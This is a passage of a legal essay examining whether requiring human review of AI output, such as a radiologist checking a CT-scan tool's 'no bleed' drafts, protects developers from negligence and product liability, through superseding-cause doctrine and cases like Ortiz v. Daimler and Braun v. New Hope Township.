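# Does Requiring Human Review Shield AI Developers from Responsibility for Foreseeable Errors?

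## Human review and the rules of liability it meets

Human review of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person checks an AI system's output, or supervises the system while it runs, before harm can result. Lawmakers and AI companies ask for it in medicine, insurance, hiring, credit and other fields, largely because AI systems make errors that nobody knows how to fully remove. Review also affects liability, meaning who must pay when something goes wrong. If a reviewer misses an error and it hurts somebody, both the reviewer and the company whose system made the error could be blamed, and the company has an obvious reason to blame the reviewer.

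Such a dispute involves four parties. The developer is the company that builds the AI system and sells it or makes it available. The deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital, an employer or a public agency. The reviewer is the person, usually an employee of the deployer, whose job is to check the system's output or supervise its operation. The injured person may be a patient, a job applicant or a pedestrian. These roles can overlap. A hospital that trains its own diagnostic model is both developer and deployer, and a doctor in sole practice is both deployer and reviewer.

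### Where a review requirement comes from

A review requirement is a rule that a human must check or supervise the system, and some of these rules are law. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, a health care practitioner may use AI for diagnosis only if the practitioner reviews all records created with it, to standards that the Texas Medical Board develops. The practitioner must also tell patients about the AI. The section on AI has no rule for the company that built the tool. Under similar federal rules, a private insurer in the Medicare Advantage programme must have a physician or another suitable professional review a decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary before issuing it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026).

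The European Union's AI Act spreads oversight duties more widely, across developers and deployers. The current oversight rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it safely and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For systems that identify people remotely from their bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, though deployers may organise the work as they like. These duties do not apply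 yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the oversight rule takes effect on 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for the other.

Contracts and product terms are a second source of human review requirements. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires review for many high-risk uses of the company's models, including diagnosis, lending, hiring and decisions on public benefits. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" each recommendation before anyone delivers it as advice or acts on it, and must have the authority to change it. That person "remains responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness of what is delivered or decided". The policy waives review for some decisions wholly in the individual's favour, such as paying an insurance claim. An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* makes the business customer "solely responsible" for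 evaluating the output, with human review "as appropriate".

Clauses like these divide responsibility between the developer and its customer. They may also affect who ultimately pays, since the same OpenAI terms require the customer to cover the company's losses from certain third-party claims. But the terms do not waive the claims of a patient who never agreed to them.

Deployers also set up review without any outside rule, because they think it prudent. For example, a hospital might have a senior radiologist audit a sample of AI-assisted diagnoses. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) include this arrangement in their framework for human oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They insist that oversight is deliberate, so an organisation has to assign it to particular people and train them. Such review is only partly voluntary. In *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, Mayrhofer (2025)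 explains that a business under German law must select, instruct and supervise its staff with care, must in principle do the same for its technical devices, and must coordinate the two. The courts demand only what is possible and reasonable, but a deployer that lets staff and software work together with no arrangement for checking may be at fault for that alone.

### Three different jobs called review

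In the most familiar arrangement, a reviewer approves each output before it takes effect, but the reviewer's power varies. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use ideas from the theory of computation to distinguish a reviewer who can only let the machine proceed or halt it from one who supplies the final answer. For example, a driver whose route planner shows one route can only accept or reject it, while a driver who sees several can choose among them. The time allowed for review matters as much as the reviewer's formal power. In one lawsuit that the Congressional Research Service describes, members of a private health plan allege that an algorithm let the insurer's physicians deny claims in batches without meaningfully reviewing any of them.

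Supervising a running system differs from approving each output, because the supervisor watches the system and steps in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's separate rule for AI that controls dangerous equipment requires that a qualified individual be able to observe the equipment and stop it at any time, and that any limits on speed, force or dose hold independently of the model. Gaube and colleagues call the transfer of control to a human "handover", and point out that it works only if the human already understands the situation well.

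A person may also use the output as one input among several. A doctor, for example, may weigh a tool's score together with the patient's history, an examination and a blood test, and the decision is the doctor's own. Chiodo and colleagues describe a more intensive form, in which human and machine pass the work back and forth. They find that as the human takes a greater part, it becomes easier to explain how the system reached its result but harder to say who was responsible for it.

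Depending on the reviewer's job, a lapse may be signing off on a wrong finding, failing to press a button in time, or making a bad decision with other evidence available. A court therefore learns little from hearing only that there was "a human in the loop."

### A scan-reading tool and its errors

In a hypothetical case, a developer sells hospitals a tool that reads CT scans of the head for bleeding. For each scan, the tool drafts a finding of "bleed" or "no bleed". The developer's terms require a radiologist to check the draft against the images and correct it if necessary before it goes to the treating doctor.

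Over 100,000 scans, the tool makes 1,000 dangerous errors (1 per cent of scans), each time drafting "no bleed" for a patient who is bleeding. Radiologists catch 700 of these, and the remaining 300 (0.3 per cent of scans) reach patients. The catch rate, which is the share of errors that reviewers detect and correct, is therefore 70 per cent. This figure is an assumption, and real catch rates must be established by evidence.

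The developer knew from its own tests that the tool misses some small bleeds. The errors were therefore foreseeable, because a reasonable developer would expect errors of this kind even though nobody could predict which scans would produce them. One of the 300 patients suffers brain damage that prompt treatment would have prevented. A competent radiologist would have seen the bleed on that patient's scan. Also, if the tool had drafted "bleed", the radiologist would have confirmed it and treatment would have begun in time.

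### What the patient has to prove

The patient's most general claim is negligence, the branch of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that deals with carelessness. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis of liability for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots and agents. Courts have begun to hear the first large batch of tort suits about these models.

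A negligence claim has five elements. The defendant must have owed the injured person a duty of care, and must have breached it by failing to act with reasonable care. The breach must be a factual cause of the harm, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. It must also be a proximate cause, meaning a factual cause close enough to the harm, in law, for the defendant to be liable. Finally, there must be actual harm. In the scan case, 700 of the tool's errors do not meet this last element, because the radiologists corrected them and the patients suffered no injury from them. Review therefore prevents many possible claims against the developer before causation is considered. The dispute is over whether it also protects the developer from liability for the other 300.

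The Judicial Council of California, which makes policy for the state's courts, publishes model jury instructions in fairly plain English. They are a convenient guide to the common-law rules, although details differ from state to state. Under the council's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), the plaintiff must prove that the defendant was negligent, that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. The judge, rather than the jury, decides whether a duty existed.

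Carelessness and causation really are separate findings. In a case before the Supreme Court of California about a twelve-year-old who drowned in a lake, the jury had found that the defendants were negligent but that their negligence was not a proximate cause of the death. (The court went on to disapprove the wording of the causation instruction those jurors had received.)

Courts often decide whether a defendant was careless by comparing the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, uses the usual formula, named after the American judge Learned Hand, under which there is a breach if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. If an improvement to the scan tool would have removed the errors, the developer can argue that the relevant P is close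 to 0.3 per cent, not 1 per cent, because radiologists stop most errors before they do damage. This is a respectable argument that the developer took reasonable care, which is different from claiming that a careless developer escapes liability because someone else was careless afterwards.

In a product liability claim, as the Congressional Research Service explains, the plaintiff must generally show that a product was defective in its manufacture, design or warnings, and that the defect caused the injury. The plaintiff does not have to show that the maker was careless, which is why lawyers call this strict liability. The patient would argue that a tool that overlooks small bleeds has a design defect, but would still have to prove causation. A plaintiff can also bring a negligence claim alongside a product liability claim. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1220. Negligence* (2025)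 is for plaintiffs who allege that someone designed or supplied a product negligently.

Courts have not settled whether AI software counts as a product. Many used to confine product liability to tangible things, but some have more recently extended it to software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a chatbot's effect on a young user, a federal district court treated the chatbot as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as a missing age check. It dismissed the parts of the claim that rested on what the chatbot expressed. If a court treats the software as a service instead, lawyers at Epstein Becker Green expect in *Built to Blame* that it will apply a negligence analysis and ask whether the service met the relevant professional standard. A court could plausibly classify a diagnostic tool as either a product or a service.

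### Why the patient might sue the developer too

The radiologist and the hospital are the most obvious defendants, and the patient could sue only them. One reason to sue the developer too is to recover more money. Mayrhofer notes that victims usually find a business easier to identify than the individual who worked with the AI, and that the business is usually better able to pay. Mayrhofer is comparing an employer with its employee, but the point about ability to pay can also apply to a developer, at least when the radiologist's insurance or the hospital's funds don't cover the cost of lifelong care.

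A person hurt by a product can sue its manufacturer for negligence without having a contract with it. In the nineteenth century, they could generally sue only the seller they had dealt with. Lawfare traces the end of that limit to *MacPherson v. Buick*, an early twentieth-century case about a car, which opened the way to negligence claims against manufacturers.

The rules on shared harm are another reason. When a tool and a radiologist together cause brain damage, the injury cannot be divided into a part caused by each. The Judicial Council of California's *Civil Jury Instructions* (2026) still cite a 1958 decision under which each wrongdoer is liable for all of an indivisible injury, even if they did not act together. Many states, California included, have since limited that rule, but where it survives, the patient may collect full damages from any defendant who can pay.

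### The shield argument

The developer's reply uses the review requirement as a shield. In its simplest form it runs as follows.

1. Someone else had to check the output.
2. A competent check would have caught the error.
3. So the failed check caused the harm.
4. So the developer is not liable.

In the scan case, both premises are true. The terms required the radiologist to check, and a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed. In other cases, Step 1 may be weaker than it looks if the supposed reviewer had no time or authority to change anything. Step 2 fails if no competent person could have seen the error. Htin raises this difficulty for tools that hospitals buy because they detect patterns humans cannot see, which clinicians therefore cannot verify.

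Even if both premises are true, the word "caused" in step 3 is ambiguous. If step 3 means that the failed check was *a* cause of the brain damage, it is correct but helps the developer very little. If it means that the failed check was the *only* cause, it does not follow from the earlier steps. Without the radiologist's lapse, the hospital would have treated the bleed in time. Without the tool's error, the draft would have read "bleed", the radiologist would have confirmed it even with the same lapse, and the hospital would also have treated the bleed in time. Each mistake was necessary for the injury, so each is a factual cause of it.

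Under the Judicial Council of California's jury instruction on multiple causes, a negligent defendant whose conduct was a substantial factor cannot escape responsibility "just because some other person, condition, or event was also a substantial factor". According to the decisions collected under it, a plaintiff also does not have to prove that the defendant's negligence was the only cause. The instruction is written for negligence claims, and a judge would have to modify it for a product liability claim.

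The developer still has one causal defence under the same authorities, because conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. If the radiologist would have dismissed the bleed even after a correct draft from the tool, for example, the tool's error would have made no difference to the patient. The defence depends on showing that the error was irrelevant, and somebody's failure to catch it does not show that.

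Step 4 also has a gap, because none of the four steps supplies a rule that would release a careless developer from liability. The usual statement of the law is section 431 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American common law on which judges often rely. Under that section, as quoted in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation*, negligent conduct is a legal cause of harm if it was a substantial factor in bringing the harm about and there is "no rule of law relieving the actor from liability". A careless developer whose error was a substantial factor is therefore liable unless such a rule applies. A statute might supply one, as might the doctrine of superseding cause, under which a later act or omission ends the earlier wrongdoer's liability. *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* classes that doctrine as a defence, so the developer must raise and prove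 it.

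## When a later person's mistake ends the first wrongdoer's liability

Superseding cause is the main rule that might release a careless developer from liability. An intervening force actively helps to produce the harm after the defendant has been careless. A superseding cause is an intervening force that also releases the defendant. Chief Judge Wells (2022), in *Meghan Handy, et al. v. Box Hill Surgery Center LLC, et al*, takes both definitions from sections 440 and 441 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. If a radiologist's lapse is an intervening force but not a superseding cause, the radiologist and the developer may both owe the patient damages.

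Whether the first wrongdoer stays liable usually depends on foreseeability. Under section 447, a third person's negligent act does not supersede if any of three conditions is met: the first wrongdoer should have realised that somebody might act that way, a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would not find the act highly extraordinary, or the act was a normal consequence of the situation and not extraordinarily negligent.

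A reviewer who misses an error in the tool's draft, such as a radiologist who overlooks a bleed, fails to remove an existing danger but adds no new one. The Restatement has a separate rule for failures of that kind.

### Failing to prevent harm that someone else set in motion

Under section 452(1), a third person's failure to prevent the harm is not a superseding cause. Section 452(2) makes an exception where, "because of lapse of time or otherwise", the duty to prevent the harm has shifted to the third person. When the duty shifts in this sense, all of it passes to the third person, who alone is liable.

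Justice Moise (1966) explained the rule for the Supreme Court of New Mexico in *Baker v. Fryar*. A contractor laying sprinkler pipes at an air force base had left an open hole, about thirty inches deep, near the kerb outside the officers' club. The club's board accepted the work on 1 September 1959 and could hardly have missed the hole. On 24 September, Rose Baker stepped into it after dark on her way to her car. The trial judge found both the contractor and the board negligent, but held that the board's negligence superseded the contractor's.

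The judge had relied on an earlier New Mexico decision, under which an owner who discovers a danger takes over the contractor's responsibility. Moise thought this rule was "too broadly stated". An owner's knowledge may end the contractor's liability in exceptional cases, but does not do so automatically. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the judge to reconsider under this narrower rule.

Under the official comment quoted in Moise, a person who fails in a duty to step in becomes liable alongside the original wrongdoer, who remains liable. In the comment's illustration, a workman digs a trench for a householder and replaces the pavement badly. The householder knows that it is dangerous and the city has notice of it, but neither acts. When a pedestrian falls several weeks later, all three are liable. Section 393 applies the same idea to goods. In substance, a business that supplies a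 dangerous item can remain liable even though somebody else had a duty to inspect it.

This defeats the simplest form of the shield argument. A review requirement gives the radiologist a duty to check, but it does not end the developer's own duty. The developer must point to something else that shifted that duty.

The newer Restatement (Third), on physical and emotional harm, uses a simpler test, known as the scope-of-risk test. Section 34 of the 2005 draft that Goldberg and Zipursky criticise in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* limits liability to "those harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". Selling a tool that misses small bleeds is careless because bleeding patients may go without treatment. The patient in the scan case suffered that harm, so it falls within the risk even though a radiologist's lapse came in between.

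Goldberg and Zipursky illustrate the test's limits with a carelessly made car that stalls on a railway line. The manufacturer is not liable if a train driver maliciously runs the car down or if a sinkhole swallows it. Section 34 treats the two events alike because both are too odd to be among the risks that made it careless to build the car that way.

Wright (2003), in *The Grounds and Extent of Legal Responsibility*, disputes that courts work this way, arguing that superseding cause is a separate limit on liability and that the results of the cases do not fit a single test of whether the harm matches the risk. The dispute hardly matters when a reviewer overlooks a bleed, because a lapse of attention is ordinary under any test. It matters more when a reviewer sees the error and does nothing.

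### The truck driver who did not brake

A recent California case tested the shield argument, with a truck driver in the reviewer's place. In June 2020, Jobanjit Singh failed to brake in time and drove a Freightliner Cascadia truck into the back of Lupe Ortiz's car at over 55 miles per hour. Ortiz had stopped, or nearly stopped, at a red light. The crash killed her and her passenger.

Daimler Truck built the Cascadia in August 2018 without its own collision avoidance system, Detroit Assurance 4.0, because the dealer had not ordered it. The system warns the driver of an obstacle, then pulses the brakes, and stops the truck if the driver still does not react. According to the court's opinion, in FindLaw's *Ariel de Jesus Ortiz et al. v. Daimler Truck North America LLC*, the list price was $4,324, though there was evidence that Daimler charged about half that. Two experts said a truck with the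 system would not have hit the car.

Three of Ortiz's children sued Daimler in strict product liability and negligence. The trial court gave Daimler summary judgment, rejecting the claims without a trial. Its reasoning was, in outline, the shield argument. Because an attentive driver could have avoided the accident without the system, the court concluded that the driver, not the design, was the proximate cause. It also concluded that Daimler owed no relevant duty.

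On 24 June 2025 California's Court of Appeal for the Third District reversed that judgment and sent the case back. The court accepted that Singh could have driven the truck safely, and nobody disputed that he was a proximate cause. But an injury can have several proximate causes, and a foreseeable act by a third person does not relieve the original wrongdoer of liability. Drivers fail to brake because they are drunk, distracted, dazzled by the sun, sleepy or ill, and Daimler had designed the system for those failures. A jury could therefore find that the system's absence was also a proximate cause.

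The court relied on three earlier cases in which human error had not by itself ruled out liability. In the first, a worker forgot to latch a chain across the entrance to a scissor lift and fell about twelve feet. The maker also had a design with a self-closing gate. In the second, the operator of a cotton picker kicked at a rock jammed in the running machine and had no emergency switch within reach. In the third, a drunk driver hit a telephone booth whose door had allegedly jammed with a man inside. Each time the court left causation, or the foreseeability on which it depended, to a jury. The cotton picker's operator knew he should switch the machine off first, so even a conscious shortcut did not automatically free the maker from liability.

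The court also reasoned that a truck maker's duty to guard against careless drivers would be meaningless if the careless driver were always the only proximate cause, because no victim could ever enforce it. The same would be true of a developer's duty to reduce errors if the reviewer alone were responsible for every missed error.

Daimler also argued that it would have broken its contract by fitting a system the customer had not ordered. The court replied that a manufacturer that contracts to sell a defective product "cannot use that contract as a shield" against an injured third party. The patient, like Ortiz, was not a party to the contract, although terms that require a radiologist's review differ from an order for a truck without the system.

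Daimler's best precedent was *Modisette v. Apple*, which Apple won. A driver using FaceTime had crashed, and the victims blamed Apple for not disabling the app at highway speed. The *Ortiz* court distinguished the case because it involved two products, a phone and a car, and because liability there might have extended to anyone who sells a map or a cup of coffee that could distract a driver. A scan tool is more like the truck than the phone, since the patient is complaining about an error in the output that the radiologist had to check.

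Bowman and Brooke's *California Court of Appeal Rules Against Manufacturer on ADAS Claim* (2025), a law firm alert, notes that the court in *Ortiz* did not decide whether Daimler had been careless or whether the truck was defective when its risks were weighed against its benefits. Under the ruling, a maker can still try to show that the missing system would not have stopped a particular crash.

The roles were also the reverse of those in the scan case. Singh was driving and the missing machine would have been his backup, whereas the scan tool drafts the finding and the radiologist is the backup. If anything, this difference helps the patient's claim, because the tool gave the radiologist a wrong answer, while the truck did nothing to mislead Singh.

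### The reviewer who sees the error

Foreseeability does not explain every case. In *Proximate Cause Decoded*, Grady pays more attention to what the second person knew. If that person omits a "corrective precaution", Grady's term for a step that makes up for someone else's earlier negligence, through mere inattention, both wrongdoers remain liable.

In one of Grady's examples, a car dealer fitted a wheel carelessly. The wheel came off on a busy road, and another driver carelessly hit the stranded motorist. The appeal court held both the dealer and the driver liable. In an 1898 Massachusetts case, by contrast, a railway had let its platform become soaked with oil, a worker dropped a match, and the railway was not held liable for the fire. Grady finds that modern courts hold the first wrongdoer liable in such cases.

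The first wrongdoer's liability ends if a responsible person who owes the victim a duty recognises the danger and deliberately or recklessly does nothing. In a 1908 Arkansas case, a company carelessly threw away live blasting caps and a child found them. His parents knew the caps might be live but let him keep them, and he traded them to another child, who was hurt. The court held that the parents' failure ended the company's liability.

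Grady explains this by incentives. The injured child's family would prefer to sue a company with money, so parents like these would have little reason to act unless the law made them solely liable. That reasoning is less convincing for a radiologist, who usually has insurance and a licence to protect, and whose hospital is worth suing.

The line between inattention and knowledge is also less firm than it looks. In the Restatement's pavement illustration, the householder knew about the danger, yet the workman remained liable. The cotton picker's operator also knew what he was doing, although he was the victim and not a third person. The cases can perhaps be reconciled if Grady's exception requires recklessness and not just knowledge. Grady claims only that a deliberate failure will likely end the first wrongdoer's liability.

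### A road sign and a contaminated drug

The shifted-duty exception succeeded in the South Dakota case *Braun v. New Hope Township*, with only Justice Sabers (2002) dissenting. In the spring of 1997, the township put a "ROAD CLOSED" sign in the middle of a road, about three-quarters of a mile from a washout. An employee of the farm company T-Lakota pulled the sign out to get a wide implement past, breaking the post. He and a farmer, Scott Rozell, propped the sign against some rocks. Rozell promised to come back and fix it but forgot.

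When Rozell returned a few days later, members of the township's board had already put the sign back up, on the right-hand side of the road and lower than before. About three weeks later, Larry Braun, who said he never saw the sign, drove into the washout and was severely injured.

The majority held that the duty had shifted to the township. It gave three reasons: time had passed, state law separately required the township to guard damaged roads, and the township had performed that duty, though badly. Rozell and T-Lakota had no reason to expect a careless repair. The majority added that if they remained liable after three weeks, nothing would stop them from being liable after ten years. It drew on an Oklahoma case in which a state had left a ditch unmarked for seven months, and on a Minnesota case in which a village had not inspected an electric pole for over seventeen months.

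Sabers would have applied the ordinary rule in section 452(1) and let a jury decide. Sabers thought that three weeks was not long enough to make an accident unforeseeable as a matter of law, and that the township's legal duty could not excuse everyone else's negligence.

The dissent is more persuasive about time, since three weeks is no longer than the "several weeks" in the Restatement's illustration. The majority's stronger argument is that the township took over the danger and dealt with it. A developer could try to make the same argument about the radiologist who, like the township, has an independent professional duty and performed it badly.

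But the township knew about that particular washout and sign, whereas a radiologist who overlooks a bleed doesn't know there is an error to correct. The majority also stressed that Rozell and T-Lakota were no longer creating the danger that hurt Braun. The tool's wrong draft, by contrast, was still in front of the radiologist when the radiologist missed the bleed.

The majority accepted that an agreement can also shift a duty. In the illustration it quotes, a workman forgets to put barriers and flares round a trench, remembers on the way home and turns back. He meets his foreman, who promises to see to it and sends him home. The workman is not liable when the foreman forgets too and a motorist drives into the trench.

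A developer would have a weak argument if it compared its terms of use to the foreman's promise. The foreman had authority over the workman and took charge of one trench on one night, knowing that it had no barriers. A hospital that accepts standard terms agrees to look for errors that nobody has yet identified, while the developer keeps supplying the tool that makes them.

In the Maryland case that Wells decided, a physician injected Brenda Rozek in August 2012 with a steroid from a compounding pharmacy, and she died of fungal meningitis. The jury found that the physician had breached the standard of care and caused her death. But it also found that the pharmacy's negligence was a superseding cause, so the physician was not liable.

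Rozek's family objected that the pharmacy had done nothing after the injection and so could not have intervened. Wells answered that the family had also treated the physician's earlier purchases from the pharmacy as negligent, and that the pharmacy had failed to sterilise the vials after those purchases began. Under section 442(f) of the Restatement, the later wrongdoer's degree of blame counts. There was evidence that the pharmacy had knowingly sent out contaminated drugs, and its president was sentenced to fourteen years in prison. The appeal court decided only that the jury had enough evidence to consider the defence.

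A developer could easily misuse this case. The pharmacy supplied the dangerous product and the physician used it, so the pharmacy corresponds to the developer in the scan case. The decision would help a hospital whose developer had secretly shipped a tool the developer knew was broken, but it does not protect a supplier from liability when a user makes an ordinary mistake. The Maryland rule quoted in Wells supports the same conclusion. Under that rule, an intermediary's negligent failure to prevent harm ends the first wrongdoer's liability only when the failure is "so extraordinary as to not have been reasonably foreseeable".

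### Intermediate examination in English law

English courts drew a similar distinction in cases about defective goods. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), which concerned an alleged snail in an opaque bottle of ginger beer, Lord Atkin held that a manufacturer owes consumers a duty of care when its product reaches them as it left the factory, with "no reasonable possibility of intermediate examination". Read literally, those words would help a developer who requires human review, because the requirement makes examination compulsory rather than merely possible.

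Later courts did not read them so literally. In *Grant v Australian Knitting Mills* (1936), chemicals left in woollen underwear gave the buyer dermatitis. The makers were liable even though the buyer could have washed the underwear first, because they had sold it ready to wear and no ordinary inspection would have revealed the chemicals.

*Taylor v Rover* (1966) had the opposite outcome. A splinter from a badly hardened chisel injured a worker's eye. The employer had kept the chisel in use despite knowing that a splinter had flown off it before. The court held that this broke the chain of causation between the maker and the injury. Actual knowledge was decisive, as in Grady's cases.

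*Kubach v Hollands* (1937) is more helpful to developers. A chemical supplier had told its customer to test the chemicals before use. The customer sold them untested to a school, and the supplier was not liable when they exploded in a lesson. A court that followed this case might let a clear instruction to check protect the developer even when the reviewer's lapse was inadvertent. But it would have to ignore an important difference between the two checks, because a simple test would have identified the chemical for certain, while a competent radiologist can look carefully at a scan and still miss a small bleed.

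### Is foreseeability enough?

The American rules discussed so far rest largely on the idea that a later person's foreseeable mistake does not excuse the first wrongdoer. Goldberg and Zipursky object that this would make far too many people liable. They read section 34 and its companion sections to mean that anyone who carelessly raises the risk of another person's wrong is liable for the resulting injury, and that the jury divides the damages. They call this "negligent enabling" and argue that it misstates the law.

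Their evidence is a long series of cases in which courts refused to impose liability for foreseeable wrongs. Banks are not liable for lending money to car buyers with bad driving records. Phone makers have not had to pay for their customers' distracted driving, and gun makers have largely defeated claims that their marketing led to shootings.

Most courts also refuse to hold a social host liable for an adult guest who drives home drunk. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the hosts of a New Year's party knew that a guest tended to drink too much. He crashed on the way home, killing one person and severely injuring three. The Supreme Court of Canada held that even if the hosts could have foreseen the crash, they owed the victims no duty, because a guest "does not park his autonomy at the door". A developer could make the same argument about a radiologist, a trained professional who is answerable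 for their own work.

Goldberg and Zipursky also report the arguments for section 34. Judges used to look for a single "final" cause of each injury, which took many questions away from juries. Juries can now divide damages by percentage, so they no longer have to choose one culprit. Goldberg and Zipursky reply that nobody has systematically studied whether judges usurp the jury's role.

The best answer to their objection, at least for the scan tool, comes from their own account. They accept liability for what they call concurrent negligence, in which the first person's conduct endangers people whether or not anybody else does wrong. If a careless driver leaves a wreck jutting into the road and a second careless driver hits it and then a pedestrian, both are liable, because the wreck could have hurt somebody even if everyone else had driven well. Careless gun marketing is different because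 it hurts people only through another person's wrong.

The scan tool can fall on either side of this line. If careful radiologists sometimes miss small bleeds after reading a "no bleed" draft, the tool endangers patients even when the reviewer isn't careless, and the developer resembles the driver who left the wreck. If every competent radiologist would catch every such error, the tool is dangerous only when the reviewer is careless, and the developer is closer to the party host. So evidence about how often careful reviewers miss errors, which the next section covers, helps determine which category the case belongs in as well as foreseeability. *Ortiz* fits the narrower theory well, since a driver can fall ill or be blinded by the sun without being careless.

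Goldberg and Zipursky also give a reason, independent of foreseeability, for treating people who know of the danger differently. In their example, a ski resort carelessly marks an expert run as suitable for beginners. A novice realises that the run is beyond him and sees an easy way off, but carries on because he thinks life is too short not to take chances. He would probably lose his claim against the resort, even though such behaviour is foreseeable, because his own choice overshadows the resort's mistake.

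### Three versions of the missed bleed

In the original scan case, where the radiologist overlooks the bleed, the developer's superseding cause defence should fail on nearly every authority above. The radiologist failed to prevent a harm that the tool had set in motion, the lapse was ordinary, and nothing had shifted the developer's duty. The patient still has to prove that the developer was careless or the tool defective. The developer's strongest authority is the English decision in *Kubach*. A bizarre failure by the radiologist might also be a superseding cause, but signing off too quickly on a busy shift is not bizarre.

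Suppose the radiologist recognises the bleed, knows the draft is wrong, and signs it anyway to avoid the paperwork. The developer then has a much better defence. The radiologist is a responsible professional with a duty to the patient and has recklessly ignored a known danger, so Grady's exception applies. The foreseeability test gives the same result, because most people would find such conduct highly extraordinary. The developer might not need the defence if this radiologist would have ignored a correct draft too.

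The evidence will seldom be so clear. A radiologist may notice a faint patch, wonder about it, and accept the tool's "no bleed" result because it seems certain. That radiologist has not knowingly let an error through. The tool's error contributed to the wrong judgment, so the case belongs with those in which the radiologist overlooks the bleed.

In the hardest version, the hospital has known for eight months, from its own audit, that the tool misses small bleeds, and has changed nothing. The developer can cite the long delays in the Oklahoma and Minnesota cases, and *Taylor v Rover*, where an employer kept a dangerous tool in use. Morse and Skeen, in *Brief of Appellee*, made a similar argument for the delivery company UPS in Utah, where a curtain rack fell on a man at a warehouse. They accepted for the sake of argument that a UPS truck had damaged the doorway, but the warehouse's staff had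 known about the damage for between a week and a month, and one of its executives had seen the rack hanging loose the day it fell. The trial judge ruled for UPS, though a party's brief presents the exception in its broadest form.

However, Moise treated a knowing owner as only a possible superseding cause. The hospital knew that the tool makes errors of this kind, but not that it had made one on this patient's scan, and it may have believed that its radiologists were catching them. The developer also differs from a contractor who has finished a job and left, because it knew about the small bleeds from its own tests and kept supplying the tool.

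The developer would have a stronger defense if it had offered the hospital a corrected version and the hospital had refused it, though the law on this is unsettled. The *Ortiz* court, in the opinion on FindLaw, declined to decide whether a buyer's refusal of an optional safety device protects the manufacturer. It noted that a federal court applying Virginia law had thought it does, while courts in Minnesota and Alabama had rejected that view. A developer that said nothing while the hospital kept using the tool would have a weaker claim that the whole duty had passed to the hospital, and a court would probably leave the question to a jury.

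## How often reviewers miss errors, and what a developer can foresee

A developer's superseding cause defence depends largely on what the developer could foresee. In the scan case, the developer might foresee three separate things: that the tool will sometimes be wrong, that it will draft "no bleed" for some patients with small bleeds, and that radiologists will miss the error in some of those drafts.

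Showing that the developer knew the tool would sometimes be wrong proves little, because every diagnostic test is sometimes wrong. Showing that the developer knew it overlooks small bleeds matters more, because the developer then knew which danger to guard against. But the developer could have known this and still believed that radiologists would catch every bleed the tool missed. To defeat the shield argument, the patient also needs evidence that radiologists can be expected to miss some of them.

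### Foreseeing a kind of event

The law does not require a defendant to predict the particular accident. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* (Kowert, 2017) describes a 1910 Kentucky case in which a railway carelessly derailed a tank car and petrol ran into the street. The court treated it as foreseeable that a man would ignite the petrol by lighting a cigar, but not that he would ignite it on purpose. The accidental fire was foreseeable because people light cigars in streets, even though nobody could have predicted who would do so or when.

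Whether an error was foreseeable can depend on how specifically a court describes it. A developer could not predict that its tool would miss a four-millimetre bleed on one patient's scan on a Tuesday night, but it could predict that the tool would at some point make a mistake and somebody would be hurt. Lawyers will argue for whichever description helps their side. A sensible test is whether the developer could have acted on the description beforehand. "Misses small bleeds" passes, because the developer could have trained the tool on more scans with small bleeds or warned hospitals that it might miss them.

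### Is AI too unpredictable to foresee?

Kowert also reports an argument by the legal scholar Matthew Scherer that could help developers. A system that keeps learning after it is sold may behave in ways its developer could not predict. A court might then treat that behaviour as a superseding cause and release the developer from liability.

AI systems do fail in strange ways. Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* describes an image classifier that seemed to recognise wolves but had learned to recognise snow, which was in the background of many wolf photographs in its training data. Anthropic's model Claude, put in charge of a vending machine, stocked it with metal cubes. Even the people who build these systems often cannot explain a particular output.

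Rane nevertheless thinks that developers should answer for such failures. Users cannot foresee them, because people instinctively expect a system that sounds human to reason like a human. Developers know that it does not, and they can test how it fails, so on this view unpredictability excuses them less than it excuses reviewers. For example, testing the classifier on photographs of wolves on grass would have exposed its shortcut.

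The scan case supports Rane. The developer may not know why its tool missed one bleed and found a similar one on the next scan, but its own tests had shown that the tool misses some small bleeds. A developer can predict how often a tool will err without being able to explain each error. Scherer's argument also does not apply to a tool that stays the same after it is sold.

A developer can argue more strongly that it could not have foreseen a failure when neither testing nor published work had suggested that kind of failure, especially if a customer has put a general-purpose model to a use the developer did not expect. That argument may not remain available. Htin proposes that deployers report serious failures and near misses to a central database, so that even an unforeseeable failure becomes a known risk once it has been reported often enough. Kowert expects that courts will seldom release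 developers from liability altogether, and will more often reduce their share of the damages.

### Why attentive people miss errors

Automation bias can produce two types of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission. In an error of commission, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. A wrong "no bleed" draft makes both more likely, because it gives the radiologist a wrong answer and no reason to look again.

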